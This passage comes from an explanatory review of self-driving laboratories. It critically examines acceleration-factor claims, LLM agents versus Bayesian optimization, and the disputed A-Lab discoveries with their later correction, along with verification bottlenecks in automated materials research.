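The agent outperformed Bayesian optimization (BO) on all three targets, but part of its lead came from the starting experiments. BO began with 12 random mixtures, while the agent began with five systematic ones: an equal mix of the four liquids and each liquid alone. Excluding these starting mixtures, BO needed 9 and 22 mixtures on the first two targets and the agent needed 5 and 18, which reduces the agent's lead from 11 mixtures to four on each. Each method also had only one run per target, and a different set of random starting mixtures could have changed BO's result.

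The agent also chose its own models, fitting straight lines and several curves that level off. Such curves suit absorbance readings, which rise with the amount of dye and then saturate. BO used a general-purpose Gaussian process with mostly default settings, so the agent's advantage may have come from general knowledge of curve shapes, even though it had no information about dyes. A chemist could have given BO a more suitable model by hand.

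Decision time hardly mattered, because the agent took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and BO took 16, while the robot needed about four and a half minutes to prepare and measure it.

Simulated laboratories allow many more tests of this kind. Lorup (2026), in *Openhagen Worlds*, created puzzles in which an agent must run experiments to find an answer it cannot look up. In a pilot test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85% of the harder puzzles, about ten percentage points less than a program that tracks every possible answer and picks the experiment that best separates them. The gap was larger in campaigns of eight or more linked stages, where the model solved 8 of 14 and the program solved 13. Current language models can therefore learn from experiments, but less reliably over long campaigns, which fits the memory failures at Liverpool.

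### Dividing the work

Many researchers now combine language models with statistical methods. Gupta and colleagues propose a simple method in which the language model names five promising genes or molecules and software fills the batch with their nearest neighbors. Their method performed as well as or better than the statistical methods.

Another option is to let the language model start the search. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, from the University of Liverpool, compares five language models on a hydrogen-production problem and a simulated ball game. Combining them with Bayesian optimization (BO) worked better than BO alone, mainly because the language models' hypotheses gave the search a good start. But a language model on its own sometimes beat both BO and the combination.

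A language model can also replace the surrogate model. *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model descriptions of past experiments, and the model predicts the result of a new one and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. BO can then use these predictions without the researchers having to convert each catalyst into a set of numbers.

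In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model proposes equations that could explain the results, and a statistical method chooses the next experiment. If the equations fit badly, the language model proposes others. In simulated tests, this system met the standard for success in 75 to 78% of cases, compared with 16% for a rival system that relied more heavily on a language model. Proposing new equations could help with a weakness of expected information gain, which ignores any explanation outside the model it starts with.

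### When prior knowledge replaces learning

Prior knowledge helps most when the new problem resembles published ones. Möller and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did especially well at choosing among solvents, catalysts and other categories in well-studied chemistry. For unfamiliar chemistry, they consider BO the better choice in many cases, because most of the information has to come from the laboratory's own results. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about optimizing computer code, where feedback helped language models in familiar areas but could mislead them in unfamiliar ones. Another computing study, *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), found that a language model used both its prior knowledge and its results.

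Published findings can also mislead a language model. When Yeow and colleagues withheld their background papers, the model found a study in half of its fresh runs reporting that the surfactant harms a similar catalyst, but in their own experiments the surfactant was one of the most useful ingredients. Supplying the papers made the model more likely to try the surfactant, but also made its proposals less varied. Good background papers therefore speed up a search when the answer is close to what they describe, and can slow it down otherwise.

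A planner that relies only on prior knowledge wastes time as well as experiments, because the laboratory waits for results that do not affect the next choice. A laboratory can test for this by replaying an old campaign with the results hidden from the planner. If the planner does just as well without them, it can choose all the experiments at the start. In the invented campaign of 60 experiments in six batches, a laboratory with enough equipment could then run them all at once and finish in 18 hours instead of 4.5 days.

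## Measured savings in the number of experiments

Researchers also replay old campaigns to measure how many experiments a search method saves. They give the method and a simpler reference, such as choosing recipes at random, the same task and compare their progress. The acceleration factor (AF) compares the number of experiments each needs to reach a target. The enhancement factor (EF) compares their best results after the same number of experiments, *n*:

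**AF = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the tested method needs**

**EF = tested method's best result after n experiments / reference method's best result after n experiments**

If reaching an 80% yield takes 60 experiments with random choice and 10 with an optimizer, the acceleration factor (AF) is 6. If the best yield after 10 experiments is 64% with random choice and 80% with the optimizer, the enhancement factor (EF) is 1.25.

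### The random baseline

Random choice is the most common reference for SDLs, partly because its progress is easy to calculate. Suppose a share *q* of all recipes would meet the target. The chance that *n* random experiments all miss is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the number that gives an even chance of success is:

**n = log 0.5 / log(1 − q)**

For a target that only the top 1% of recipes meet, this comes to about 69 experiments. A method with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

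The average is higher, at about 100, because a few unlucky searches run very long. Adesiji and colleagues base their theory on the number of experiments that gives an even chance of success, which a few long searches don't distort.

### How the target changes the factor

Suppose the highest possible yield of a reaction is 95%, and one recipe in 1,000 gives it. The table compares choosing recipes at random with using a hypothetical optimizer on this reaction.

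| Target yield | Share of recipes that reach it | Random experiments needed | Optimizer's experiments needed | AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 5% | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| 85% | 1% | 69 | 12 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 693 | 30 | 23 |

The AF rises from 1.4 to 23, although the optimizer and the reaction stay the same. When good recipes become ten times rarer, random choice needs about ten times as many experiments. The optimizer needs far fewer extra experiments because it uses earlier results to choose the next ones. A paper could truthfully report any of the four AFs.

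On the same data, the EF instead rises slightly and then falls. After seven experiments, the best yields are 70% for the optimizer and 60% for random choice, so the EF is 1.17. It is 1.21 after 14 experiments (85% against 70%) and 1.12 after 69 (95% against 85%). After 693 experiments, random choice has a 50% chance of having caught up with the optimizer.

The EF also depends on where the measurement scale places zero. If an optimizer finds an alloy that changes shape at 60 °C and random choice finds one that does so at 30 °C, the EF is 2. In kelvins, the same two temperatures give an EF of 1.1. The AF is the same on both scales.

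### A median of six

To find studies that measured performance against a reference, Adesiji and colleagues first searched for papers on Bayesian optimization and benchmarks. This returned 4,245 publications, but most of those outside materials science used artificial functions or lookup tables designed to be difficult. They therefore searched for "self-driving lab", which returned 111 studies. Only about 40% of these reported any direct effort to make such a comparison.

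The review by Adesiji and colleagues covers 42 studies and lists 33 acceleration factors from 23 of them. The factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The review concludes that SDLs reach top results about six times faster than random sampling, but only 19 of the 33 factors come from comparisons with random sampling, and the median of those 19 is 5.

The evidence also comes in three kinds. In a physical comparison, the laboratory runs both campaigns with new experiments. In a replay, the software chooses from experiments already done and looks up their results. In a simulation, a computer model supplies the results. Sorting the 33 factors by kind of evidence and then by reference method gives the following medians.

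| Comparison | Number of factors | Median AF | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New physical experiments | 7 | 18 | 2.5–56 |
| Replays of old data | 19 | 5 | 1.3–100 |
| Simulations | 7 | 7.4 | 1.3–25 |
| Against random choice | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Against an evenly spread set of experiments | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Against another optimizer | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| Against people | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Most of these groups are too small for their medians to mean much, and they come from different problems. This may explain the odd result that optimizers saved more experiments when compared with other optimizers than when compared with random choice.

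Physical experiments are the most realistic tests, but their high median is less encouraging than it first appears, because four of the seven used an evenly spread set of experiments as the reference. Another, a catalyst search with an AF of 20, is listed in the table as experimental, although the review's text describes it as using an older dataset. Without it, the median falls to 14.

The only remaining physical comparison with random choice is a search for gold nanoparticles with particular optical properties. Its AF in the table is 10. The search had four goals in order of priority, and random choice never met the last one in its 30 experiments, so 10 can't be an exact ratio for the complete task.

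### Why evenly spread references give large factors

A chemist can spread experiments evenly by placing them on a grid, or by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the range of every variable evenly without a grid. Either way, the chemist has to fix the number of experiments in advance, because stopping early would leave parts of the search space untested.

This makes it natural to count every experiment in the reference set, even if the best recipe came up early. The acceleration factor (AF) then depends on how fine a grid the researchers chose. A grid with twice as many points can double the AF without any improvement in the optimizer.

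Two acceleration factors (AFs) in the review depend heavily on whether repeat tests are counted. The BEAR system searched for tough 3D-printed structures, and the researchers compared it with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The table lists an AF of 18 for one target and 56 for another. These are about 1,800 divided by 100 and by 32, so they seem to count all three tests of every design. Counting each design once would reduce them to 6 and 19.

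The other system, Smart Dope, made quantum dots in a search with nine variables. It needed four experiments to beat the best of 150 evenly spread ones, and 150 divided by 4 gives the AF of 37.5 in the table. But those 150 experiments had supplied the training data for its model, so a laboratory starting from nothing would have needed 154 experiments, four more than the reference. The optimizer made good use of existing data, but the result doesn't show that an SDL could have skipped collecting them.

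### More variables

The reported factors tend to rise with the number of variables, which Adesiji and colleagues call a "blessing of dimensionality". This is to be expected, because each extra variable makes the best region a smaller part of the search space, which slows random choice more than it slows a method that learns from its results.

The table only weakly supports the idea that AF rises with the number of variables. The median AF is 2.5 for searches with up to three variables, 10 for those with four, and 7.4 for those with five or more. When only comparisons with random choice are included, the medians are 5, 5 and 6.2, based on four, seven and eight AF values respectively. Much of the apparent rise may therefore come from the researchers' choice of reference.

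### The peak in enhancement

Adesiji and colleagues also collected EF curves from physical comparisons and replays that used random choice as the reference. The curves rise, peak after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, and then decline. For a search with five variables, the peak would come after 50 to 100 experiments.

This is a useful guide to the campaign size at which an optimizer helps most, but a poor rule for when to stop. The EF can fall while the optimizer is still improving, if random choice is catching up. In the invented example, the EF is already falling by the time the optimizer finds the 95% recipe.

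The height of the peak ranged from about 1.1 to 23, mostly because studies used the same name for two different measures. Some studies compared the best results, as in the formula above, and their factors stayed between 1 and 2. Others compared the number of excellent candidates each method had found, and the factor of 23 comes from this group. The preprint of the review treated both as the same measure, but the journal version separates them.

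### Contrast and sharpness

Even with a single definition, the EF depends heavily on the problem. Its upper limit is a quantity called the contrast:

**contrast = best possible result / median result**

If the median recipe yields 50% and the best yields 95%, no method can have an EF above 1.9. In three studies of the same 3D-printed structures, the maximum EFs were only 1.1 or 1.2. Even a perfect optimizer can't achieve a large EF when ordinary designs are nearly as good as the best one, so these low values don't mean the optimizers were poor.

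Adesiji and colleagues tested this with simulated searches in which the result depended on two variables and had a single smooth peak. They ran 100 campaigns for the comparison with random choice. When they changed only the contrast, the EF reached its maximum after a similar number of experiments each time, but the maximum was higher when the contrast was higher. The AF didn't depend on contrast, because stretching the scale of the results doesn't change how hard the best recipe is to find.

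They then held contrast constant and varied sharpness, measured as the steepest slope of the landscape after scaling each variable to run from 0 to 1. Sharper peaks took more experiments to find, roughly in proportion to the slope. Sharper peaks also gave higher EFs, so the optimizer was more useful on harder problems.

Halving the width of a peak in two variables leaves only a quarter of the area near its top, so choosing experiments at random takes about four times as many. The steepest slope roughly doubles. If the number of experiments the optimizer needs rises in proportion to that slope, it needs only twice as many, so the AF doubles.

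This reasoning holds only if the optimizer can detect the slope. There is no slope to follow when a narrow peak is surrounded by flat ground, as in the earlier simulated search for extremely rare materials. Noise also hides slopes. When Adesiji and colleagues added noise, the searches took longer, especially on the sharpest landscapes.

The simulated searches needed about as many experiments per variable as those in the literature. Adesiji and colleagues take this as a sign that their landscapes resemble real ones. The evidence is weak because they chose the width of the peaks and, as they acknowledge, real landscapes may have several peaks or be much steeper in one direction than another.

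### Chemists against an optimizer

Most laboratories don't choose experiments at random, so the most relevant baseline is a good chemist's choices. Only two of the 33 factors involve people, and one of those compares people with random choice rather than with an optimizer.

The 33 don't include a much larger test with people. Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, turned a palladium-catalyzed reaction into an online game. They first measured the yields of all 1,728 combinations of 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and change how it behaves), four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations. Fifty chemists and engineers from industry and academia then chose five experiments per simulated day, for up to 20 days, and the game returned the measured yields. The team also ran Bayesian optimization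 on the same game 50 times, starting each run from five random experiments.

Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were about 15% higher than the optimizer's. By the fifteenth experiment, the optimizer was ahead on average, but its lead became statistically significant only after the fifth batch, or 25 experiments. All 50 of the optimizer's runs reached a yield above 99%, usually within 50 experiments, while 28 of the 50 chemists came within 1% of the best yield.

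Most players stopped before using all 100 experiments, some because they believed they had found the best recipe. Shields and colleagues therefore calculated two limits on human performance. The lower limit assumes players who stopped would never have improved, and the upper limit assumes they would have reached 100% in their next batch. The optimizer clearly beat the lower limit but was no better than the upper one. The true human average lies between them, so the size of the optimizer's lead is uncertain.

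The rules also favored the optimizer. Players couldn't look anything up, whereas a working chemist would start by reading about similar reactions. Shields and colleagues had already tuned the optimizer's settings on six other palladium-catalyzed reactions.

A referee quoted in the *Peer Review File* (2021) for the paper also objected that people and software started from different experiments, which can skew the comparison. The referee considered the search space a poor stand-in for larger problems because it was small enough to measure completely. The referee also saw no evidence that yields of 99% and 100% differed, since the researchers had not repeated the measurements. If they don't differ, the 28 players who reached 99% had effectively solved the problem too.

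Shields and colleagues also started the optimizer's runs with the chemists' first choices. The optimizer did better at the beginning, but its later progress hardly changed. In this game, at least, a good first batch saved few experiments in the long run.

The other comparison with people used a much simpler task. In *Tuning of Bayesian optimization for materials synthesis*, Nakayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2022) simulated a search for the best synthesis temperature, the only variable. According to Adesiji and colleagues, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimization needed ten, which gives the AF of 1.3. People can do well on such a task because they can see all their results on a single graph.

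The ten-trial result also depended on a suitable acquisition function and suitable starting values for the kernel. Nakayama and colleagues ran the study to find such settings. A chemist who had to guess them for a new material might have saved no trials.

### Luck and hindsight

None of the 33 factors is below 1. Optimizers may be that reliable, but researchers may also be less likely to publish disappointing comparisons, and more than half of the 111 SDL studies reported no comparison. The median therefore describes only the laboratories that measured and published their savings, and the typical SDL may save less.

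Luck has a large effect when each method runs only once. Suppose an optimizer always needs 12 experiments to find a top-1% recipe. Half of all random searches find their first such recipe between the 29th and the 138th experiment, which gives an AF between 2.4 and 11.5. About one random search in ten succeeds within 11 experiments, which makes the optimizer look slower than random search. Replays and simulations can average this out over many runs, but few laboratories can repeat a physical campaign 50 times.

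The dye-mixing comparison also relied on single runs. Relative to Bayesian optimization, the language-model agent had AFs of 2.1 and 1.5 on the first two targets. On the third, Bayesian optimization never found a match, so the AF was at least 4.4. The three AFs may reflect luck as much as differences between the targets.

Researchers can also choose the target after seeing the results. Adesiji and colleagues note that the target is usually either a value the researchers pick or the best performance reached in the campaign. The second choice favors the optimizer, because the acceleration factor (AF) normally keeps rising until the optimizer finds its best result.

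The AF of 100 at the top of the range comes from a replay of a search in which an SDL called Ada looked for metal films that combine high conductivity with a low processing temperature. After 100 experiments, the optimizer had covered as much of the trade-off between these goals as random choice did in 10,000. A less demanding target would probably have given a much smaller factor.

*LABO* (2026), which uses a language model to speed up Bayesian optimization, also sets a target that depends on the outcome. It compares versions of the method by how many iterations they need to reach 90% of the final optimum. If that optimum is each version's own final result, a version that soon gets stuck on a mediocre recipe can look fast. *LABO* reports the final results alongside the iteration counts, so readers can check for this.

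Hindsight can affect the choice of optimizer too. In a replay of battery data, two acquisition functions each gave an AF of 5 and a third gave an AF of 2. Researchers running a replay can try all three and report the best, but a laboratory starting a new search must choose one before it has any results.

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by choosing the target and the optimizer before the test, repeating the test, and publishing the full convergence curves. Readers could then calculate the acceleration factor (AF) for whatever target matters to them.

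### From experiments saved to days saved

The AF counts experiments, so it says how much smaller *N* becomes in the time formula for a campaign. To convert it into time, a laboratory also needs to know how many experiments it can complete per day:

**speedup of the search = AF × (experiments per day with the tested method / experiments per day with the reference method)**

Suppose random choice needs 69 experiments and the optimizer needs 12, which gives an acceleration factor (AF) of 5.75. If a new robot also completes each experiment three times as fast, the search becomes about 17 times as fast. The two gains multiply because the robot doesn't change which experiments the software chooses.

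Multiplying the AF by the gain in throughput isn't safe if the robot triples its output by running three experiments side by side, because a search in batches may take more experiments. If the search takes 15 experiments instead of 12, the AF falls to 4.6 and the speedup is about 14. A laboratory that multiplies the two gains has to measure the AF with the batch size it will use.

Parallel equipment helps random choice even more. With equipment that can prepare and measure a 96-well plate in one 18-hour round, a laboratory can run all 69 random experiments at once. An optimizer that chooses its 12 experiments one at a time needs 12 rounds, or nine days. It uses about a sixth of the materials but takes 12 times as long. In three batches of four, it would take 54 hours if 12 experiments were still enough.

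Reaching the target in fewer experiments saves time only if the laboratory then stops. In the dye-mixing test, Qin and colleagues let every campaign run for 48 mixtures, which took about four hours. The agent's campaigns therefore lasted as long as the others, even though it found its matches sooner.

Acceleration factors from different studies can also be multiplied, as Adesiji and colleagues point out, if they refer to the same level of performance. If one optimizer needs a sixth as many experiments as random choice to reach a target, and a newer one needs half as many as the first, the newer one has an acceleration factor of 12. This doesn't work if one study aimed for the top 10% of recipes and the other for the top 0.1%, or if they searched different spaces.

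Adesiji and colleagues also note that benchmarks often leave out the experiments that researchers ran to set the limits of the search space or develop the SDL. Suppose this preparation takes 40 experiments, which random choice does not need. The optimizer's total is then 52 instead of 12, and the AF falls from 5.75 to 1.3. If the laboratory can reuse the preparation for ten such searches, the optimizer needs 160 experiments against 690 for random choice, and the AF rises to 4.3.

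## Whole-campaign speed claims and whether the discoveries held up

The best-known claims about self-driving laboratories are that one did months or years of work in days. These claims compare time, whereas acceleration factors compare numbers of experiments.

| Campaign | Headline result | Time counted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, Berkeley | 41 new inorganic materials | 17 days | None measured |
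| Organic-laser search, five laboratories | 21 top-performing laser materials | Two months | 10 to 20 materials tested in earlier decades |
| CRESt, MIT | A record-setting fuel-cell catalyst | Three months | Pure palladium |
| Light steering, Sandia | Up to four times better aim | Five hours | The team's earlier method, and an expectation of years |

In each case, timing began when the equipment was already running. The claims also need different evidence. A laboratory that claims to have tuned a known system must measure an improvement and reproduce it. One that claims a new material must also identify the material and show that nobody has made it before. An explanation of why something works must predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

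### How the A-Lab makes a material

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, mainly oxides and phosphates. Its targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystals with calculated stabilities. The researchers kept only crystals that were absent from three sources: the main database of known structures, a set of recipes taken from more than 24,000 publications, and a standard handbook. Of the 432 that remained, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and the researchers chose those with readily available ingredients.

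Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how the laboratory then worked:

1. Models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five sets of starting powders for each target, and a temperature.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, then heated up to eight samples together in one of four furnaces, holding them at the chosen temperature for four hours.
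3. A robot ground up each product, and an X-ray instrument scanned it for eight minutes. Crystals scatter X-rays at particular angles, which gives each structure a pattern of peaks.
4. Software compared the pattern with those of known crystals and of the target, and estimated how much of the product was the target.
5. If no recipe gave more than 50%, an active-learning program proposed new ones.

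The program in step 5 assumes that powders usually react two at a time. It records which pairs have reacted and avoids recipes that form very stable intermediates, which leave little energy to drive the last reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, it found a route whose last step released almost ten times as much energy as before, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The original claim was 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, at 21 experiments a day (Chemistry World, 2024). In the corrected version of the paper, the laboratory made 36 targets. Thirty of these used recipes from models trained on published work and did not depend on learning from the laboratory's own results. Active learning added the other six.

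### What the critics found

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined every product that the original paper counted as a full or partial success. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 full successes.

| Problem | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
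| Very poor fit to the X-ray data | 18 |
| Structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how two metals are arranged in a crystal. They can occupy separate positions in a regular pattern (order) or be spread randomly over the same positions (disorder). Real materials are often disordered, but the Materials Project contains only ordered structures because standard calculations place whole atoms and cannot put half an atom of each metal in one position.

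Calculations predicted an ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel, Mg₃NiO₄. The order should have produced an extra X-ray peak near 21°, but the data had none. The spacing of the atoms matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made this mixture instead. They estimate that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, including five related to the pigment Naples yellow.

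In some cases the X-ray scan could not have shown whether the atoms were ordered. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so swapping them hardly changes the pattern. For a compound of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the peak that would have revealed the order lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

By this count, the laboratory made three of its 58 targets as predicted, and other chemists had already reported all three. Leeman and colleagues therefore concluded that it had discovered no new materials, although they were impressed by the robotics and the choice of recipes. They had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs and don't present their own fits as definitive. But they didn't need to prove what each sample was, because the data are not evidence of a discovery if known compounds explain them as well as a new one does.

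### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to early criticism in December 2023. VentureBeat reports that he offered new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. He also accepted that a person could analyze the X-ray data better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defense of the project as a demonstration of automation, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new, which needs the same evidence whether a person or a machine makes them.

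In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They then reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, with independent reviewers checking the work, and confirmed 36 of the 40. The other four were inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, and "novel materials" in the original title became "inorganic materials".

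The critics' count of three and the correction's count of 36 differ so much partly because they apply different standards. Leeman and colleagues asked whether the laboratory had made the predicted ordered structure. The corrected paper also counts partly disordered versions, as long as the composition and basic structure are right. Leeman and colleagues reject that standard because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The reanalysis cannot settle this part of the dispute because it used the same X-ray scans.

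The A-Lab result is still useful as evidence of fast synthesis. In 17 days, the lab made dozens of compounds for which its software had no recipe. But the result is not evidence of fast discovery, because the corrected paper lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

Two articles from 2026, *Linking Synthetic Materials Chemistry to Electrocatalytic Performance* and *Machine Learning-Empowered Electromagnetic Wave Absorbing Materials*, still credit the A-Lab with 41 new compounds, the figure from before the correction. A one-line summary on the corrected paper itself also repeats that figure.

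### What "100 times" could measure

In 2026, Scientific American reported that the A-Lab now iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The article gives no unit or baseline, so the number could mean at least three things.

The 100-fold speedup could refer to experiments per day. At the A-Lab's 2023 rate of 21 a day, a researcher 100 times slower would finish one experiment about every five days, which is plausible for someone who prepares one sample at a time and has other work. But the A-Lab would be only about 2.6 times as fast as a chemist who filled one eight-sample furnace every day.

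The claim that the A-Lab is 100 times faster could refer to the length of a round. With the heating program from 2023, a recipe at 1,000 °C takes about seven hours before the sample starts to cool. A chemist using the same program would wait just as long, and the chemist's round would have to last about a month for the A-Lab to be 100 times faster.

The third possibility is the time from an idea to an answer. Ceder told Scientific American that people lose interest when they "need to wait three months for the answer". A hundredth of three months is about 22 hours, a believable time for one pass through the A-Lab. On this reading, most of the gain comes from removing the days when a sample waits for a person or a free instrument, so a well-staffed laboratory with short queues would gain much less.

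None of these figures measures the quality of the product. The four-hour heating was short, and many samples contained prominent by-products. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 targets the laboratory failed to make. The researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

### A search for laser materials in five laboratories

The organic-laser campaign has stronger evidence for its materials. An organic laser amplifies light with a carbon-based material instead of an inorganic crystal. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and Han Hao led the study, described in the preprint *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023). Laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka built candidate molecules from standard blocks and measured how they emit light. A shared cloud program chose the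 experiments and kept two laboratories from making nearly the same molecule at once.

The Acceleration Consortium (2024), the Toronto-based network behind the project, says the teams made and tested more than 1,000 candidates in two months, while earlier researchers had tested 10 to 20 materials in a few decades. The comparison shows how much faster testing became, but it is little evidence of how much the choice of experiments contributed, because far fewer people and machines were working on the problem before.

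The 1,000 candidates came from a space of more than 150,000 possible experiments. News reports sometimes give the number of possible experiments rather than the number run. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026), for example, describes a laboratory that "navigated through billions" of possible recipes, which is the number it could have tried.

The search produced 21 top performers. The researchers then made larger amounts, sent material to Japan and confirmed the best emission in a thin-film device. This is good evidence that the new materials are useful, because the test measured the property that matters in something close to its intended use. The device is not yet a commercial laser, though, and members of the collaboration ran the test themselves.

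The project began in 2018, so the two-month search took about 3% of the first six years. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who directs the consortium, wanted to cut the path to commercialization from 25 years to two and a half. In 2024 he said it had already taken six years and was "not quite at 10 times faster yet". The speedup would have been about fourfold even if products had appeared that day, and the 25-year baseline is an estimate.

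### A fuel-cell catalyst from CRESt

Zhen Zhang, Zhichu Ren and colleagues at MIT built CRESt, a system in which a language model and active learning choose catalyst recipes, and robots make and test them. It draws on published papers, the researchers' comments and its own results. MIT News reports that CRESt explored more than 900 chemistries in 3,500 electrochemical tests. Its best catalyst gave a record power density in a fuel cell that runs on formate salt.

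According to MIT's announcement, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the search took three months and produced a catalyst containing eight elements. The main comparison is a 9.3-fold improvement over pure palladium in power density per dollar. This compares two materials, so it doesn't show how long people would have needed to find the catalyst. Because the measure combines performance with price, a catalyst with three times the power density at a third of the cost would show the same ninefold improvement as one with equal power density at a ninth of the cost.

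CRESt is clearly fast, at about 38 tests a day. The evidence covers tuning an eight-element mixture for one purpose, with a gain confirmed in a working device. A high score does not explain why those elements work well together.

### Five hours of steering light

Physicists at Sandia National Laboratories wanted to aim the kind of light that LEDs give off, which normally spreads in all directions. They shone a patterned laser beam onto a surface covered with tiny light-emitting structures. The pattern changes how the surface bends light, and the right pattern sends more of the light toward a chosen angle. In 2023 the team reported doing this with sawtooth patterns.

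Desai, Addamane and colleagues (2025), in *Self-driving lab discovers principles for steering spontaneous emission beyond conventional Fourier optics*, used software to search for better patterns. Each pattern has 3,840 pixels, far too many variables for ordinary Bayesian optimization with a few hundred experiments. They trained a generative model on 50,000 patterns to describe each one with a handful of numbers, and the optimizer searched those numbers instead. The laboratory measured each pattern ten times to average out noise.

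Sandia National Laboratories' *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control* says that the 300 experiments took about five hours, and that the team had assumed the improvement would take years. Nobody measured how long people would take. The experiments could run at one a minute because nothing had to react, dry or cool. The five hours exclude the time spent developing the surface, automating the optics and training the model. The methods section of the study's 2024 preprint describes 100 starting patterns and 1,000 further experiments, so the full set of measurements probably included more than 300 experiments. At the same rate, 1,100 experiments would take about 18 hours.

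The fourfold gain is also the best case, because the share of light going in the intended direction rose 3.8-fold at one angle but 2.2-fold on average. Desai and colleagues note that their budget limited the search, so better patterns may exist.

They went further than most optimization studies by asking what the good patterns had in common. The best ones combined the shape of a lens with the shape of a grating, the regular pattern the team had used before:

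**y = ax² + bx**

Here *x* is the position on the surface, *a* sets the strength of the lens and *b* sets the strength of the grating. The researchers then varied *a* and *b* directly in new measurements. The light steered well when *a* and *b* had the same sign, and poorly when their signs differed. Prasad Iyer, one of the physicists, told Optics and Photonics News that he would not have tried this without the self-driving laboratory, because it goes against the usual understanding of how to steer light.

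The sweep of *a* and *b* was a better check than the system's equation-finding neural network, which Sandia describes as a kind of fact-checker. The sweep produced new data, while an equation fitted to existing measurements cannot reveal an error that affects all of them. Together, the sweep and the equation support a rule about which patterns work on this surface, but they don't explain it. A lens that spreads light should not help to aim it. The researchers suggest that light trapped beneath the surface may be escaping in the right direction, but they say this needs further modeling.

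### When checking becomes the slowest step

The A-Lab's experiments took 17 days. The critics submitted their full analysis to a journal about two months after the paper appeared, and the correction took more than two years. Much of that time went to correspondence and review, but some of the delay is inherent, because a robot can make a sample far faster than a specialist can identify it.

Suppose a specialist needs a week to check the structure and novelty of one material. Checking 36 materials takes 36 weeks, and with 17 days of synthesis the project lasts a little over 38. If the robots worked ten times faster, the project would still take more than 36 weeks. This is Amdahl's law again, because verification has not sped up.

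Fast production also raises the number of false discoveries. If 100 of 1,000 samples contain a new material, an automated test that recognizes 95% of these and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest will report 95 real discoveries and 90 false ones. A chemist who makes ten samples a year can examine each one closely, but a laboratory that makes 21 a day has to rely on the test.

The pressure to go faster will probably grow. According to *From prediction to realization* (2026), AI has identified millions of crystal structures predicted to be stable, but researchers have made only several hundred of them. At the A-Lab's rate of about two successes a day, making a million would take more than 1,300 years, not counting the time needed to check the results.

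### What automated checks can do

The check that takes the fewest resources comes before synthesis. Leeman and colleagues recommend that anyone predicting new materials consider disorder explicitly, and they list several methods for calculating its effects. If a calculation shows that a target will probably turn out to be a known disordered compound, the laboratory can skip it.

After synthesis, software can try to explain the data without the new material. It can fit the X-ray pattern with every known compound the ingredients might form, and with both ordered and disordered versions of the target. Only samples that known compounds explain badly would go to a specialist. If this removed two thirds of the 36 materials in the example above, the specialist would need 12 weeks instead of 36. A single score for the fit isn't enough, because one small missing peak can rule out the predicted order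 while barely changing the score.

Better measurements of promising samples need not take long either. An extra one-hour scan of each of the 36 successes would add a day and a half to a 17-day campaign. Starting the A-Lab's scans at 5° instead of 10° would have added less than half a minute per sample at the same scan speed, and would have included the missing peak at 9.3°.

A second kind of instrument can catch errors that the first misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples are new materials, and two independent tests each recognize 95% of the new materials and wrongly accept 10% of the others. Requiring samples to pass both tests leaves about 90 real discoveries and nine false ones. Recatala Gomez (2026), in *A-Lab*, reports that the laboratory now combines X-ray diffraction with electron microscopy and a test of which elements are present. For molecules, a referee in *Reviewer Comments & Author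 Rebuttals* describes a later Liverpool laboratory with two mobile robots that combines NMR with mass spectrometry, which weighs molecules.

The tests have to fail for different reasons, though. Measuring the elements in a sample can show whether it contains both magnesium and nickel, but not whether they are ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions have the same composition. To check the ordering, Leeman and colleagues suggest neutron diffraction or single-crystal X-ray diffraction. The single-crystal method is more reliable than X-ray diffraction on a powder, but it requires growing a crystal first.

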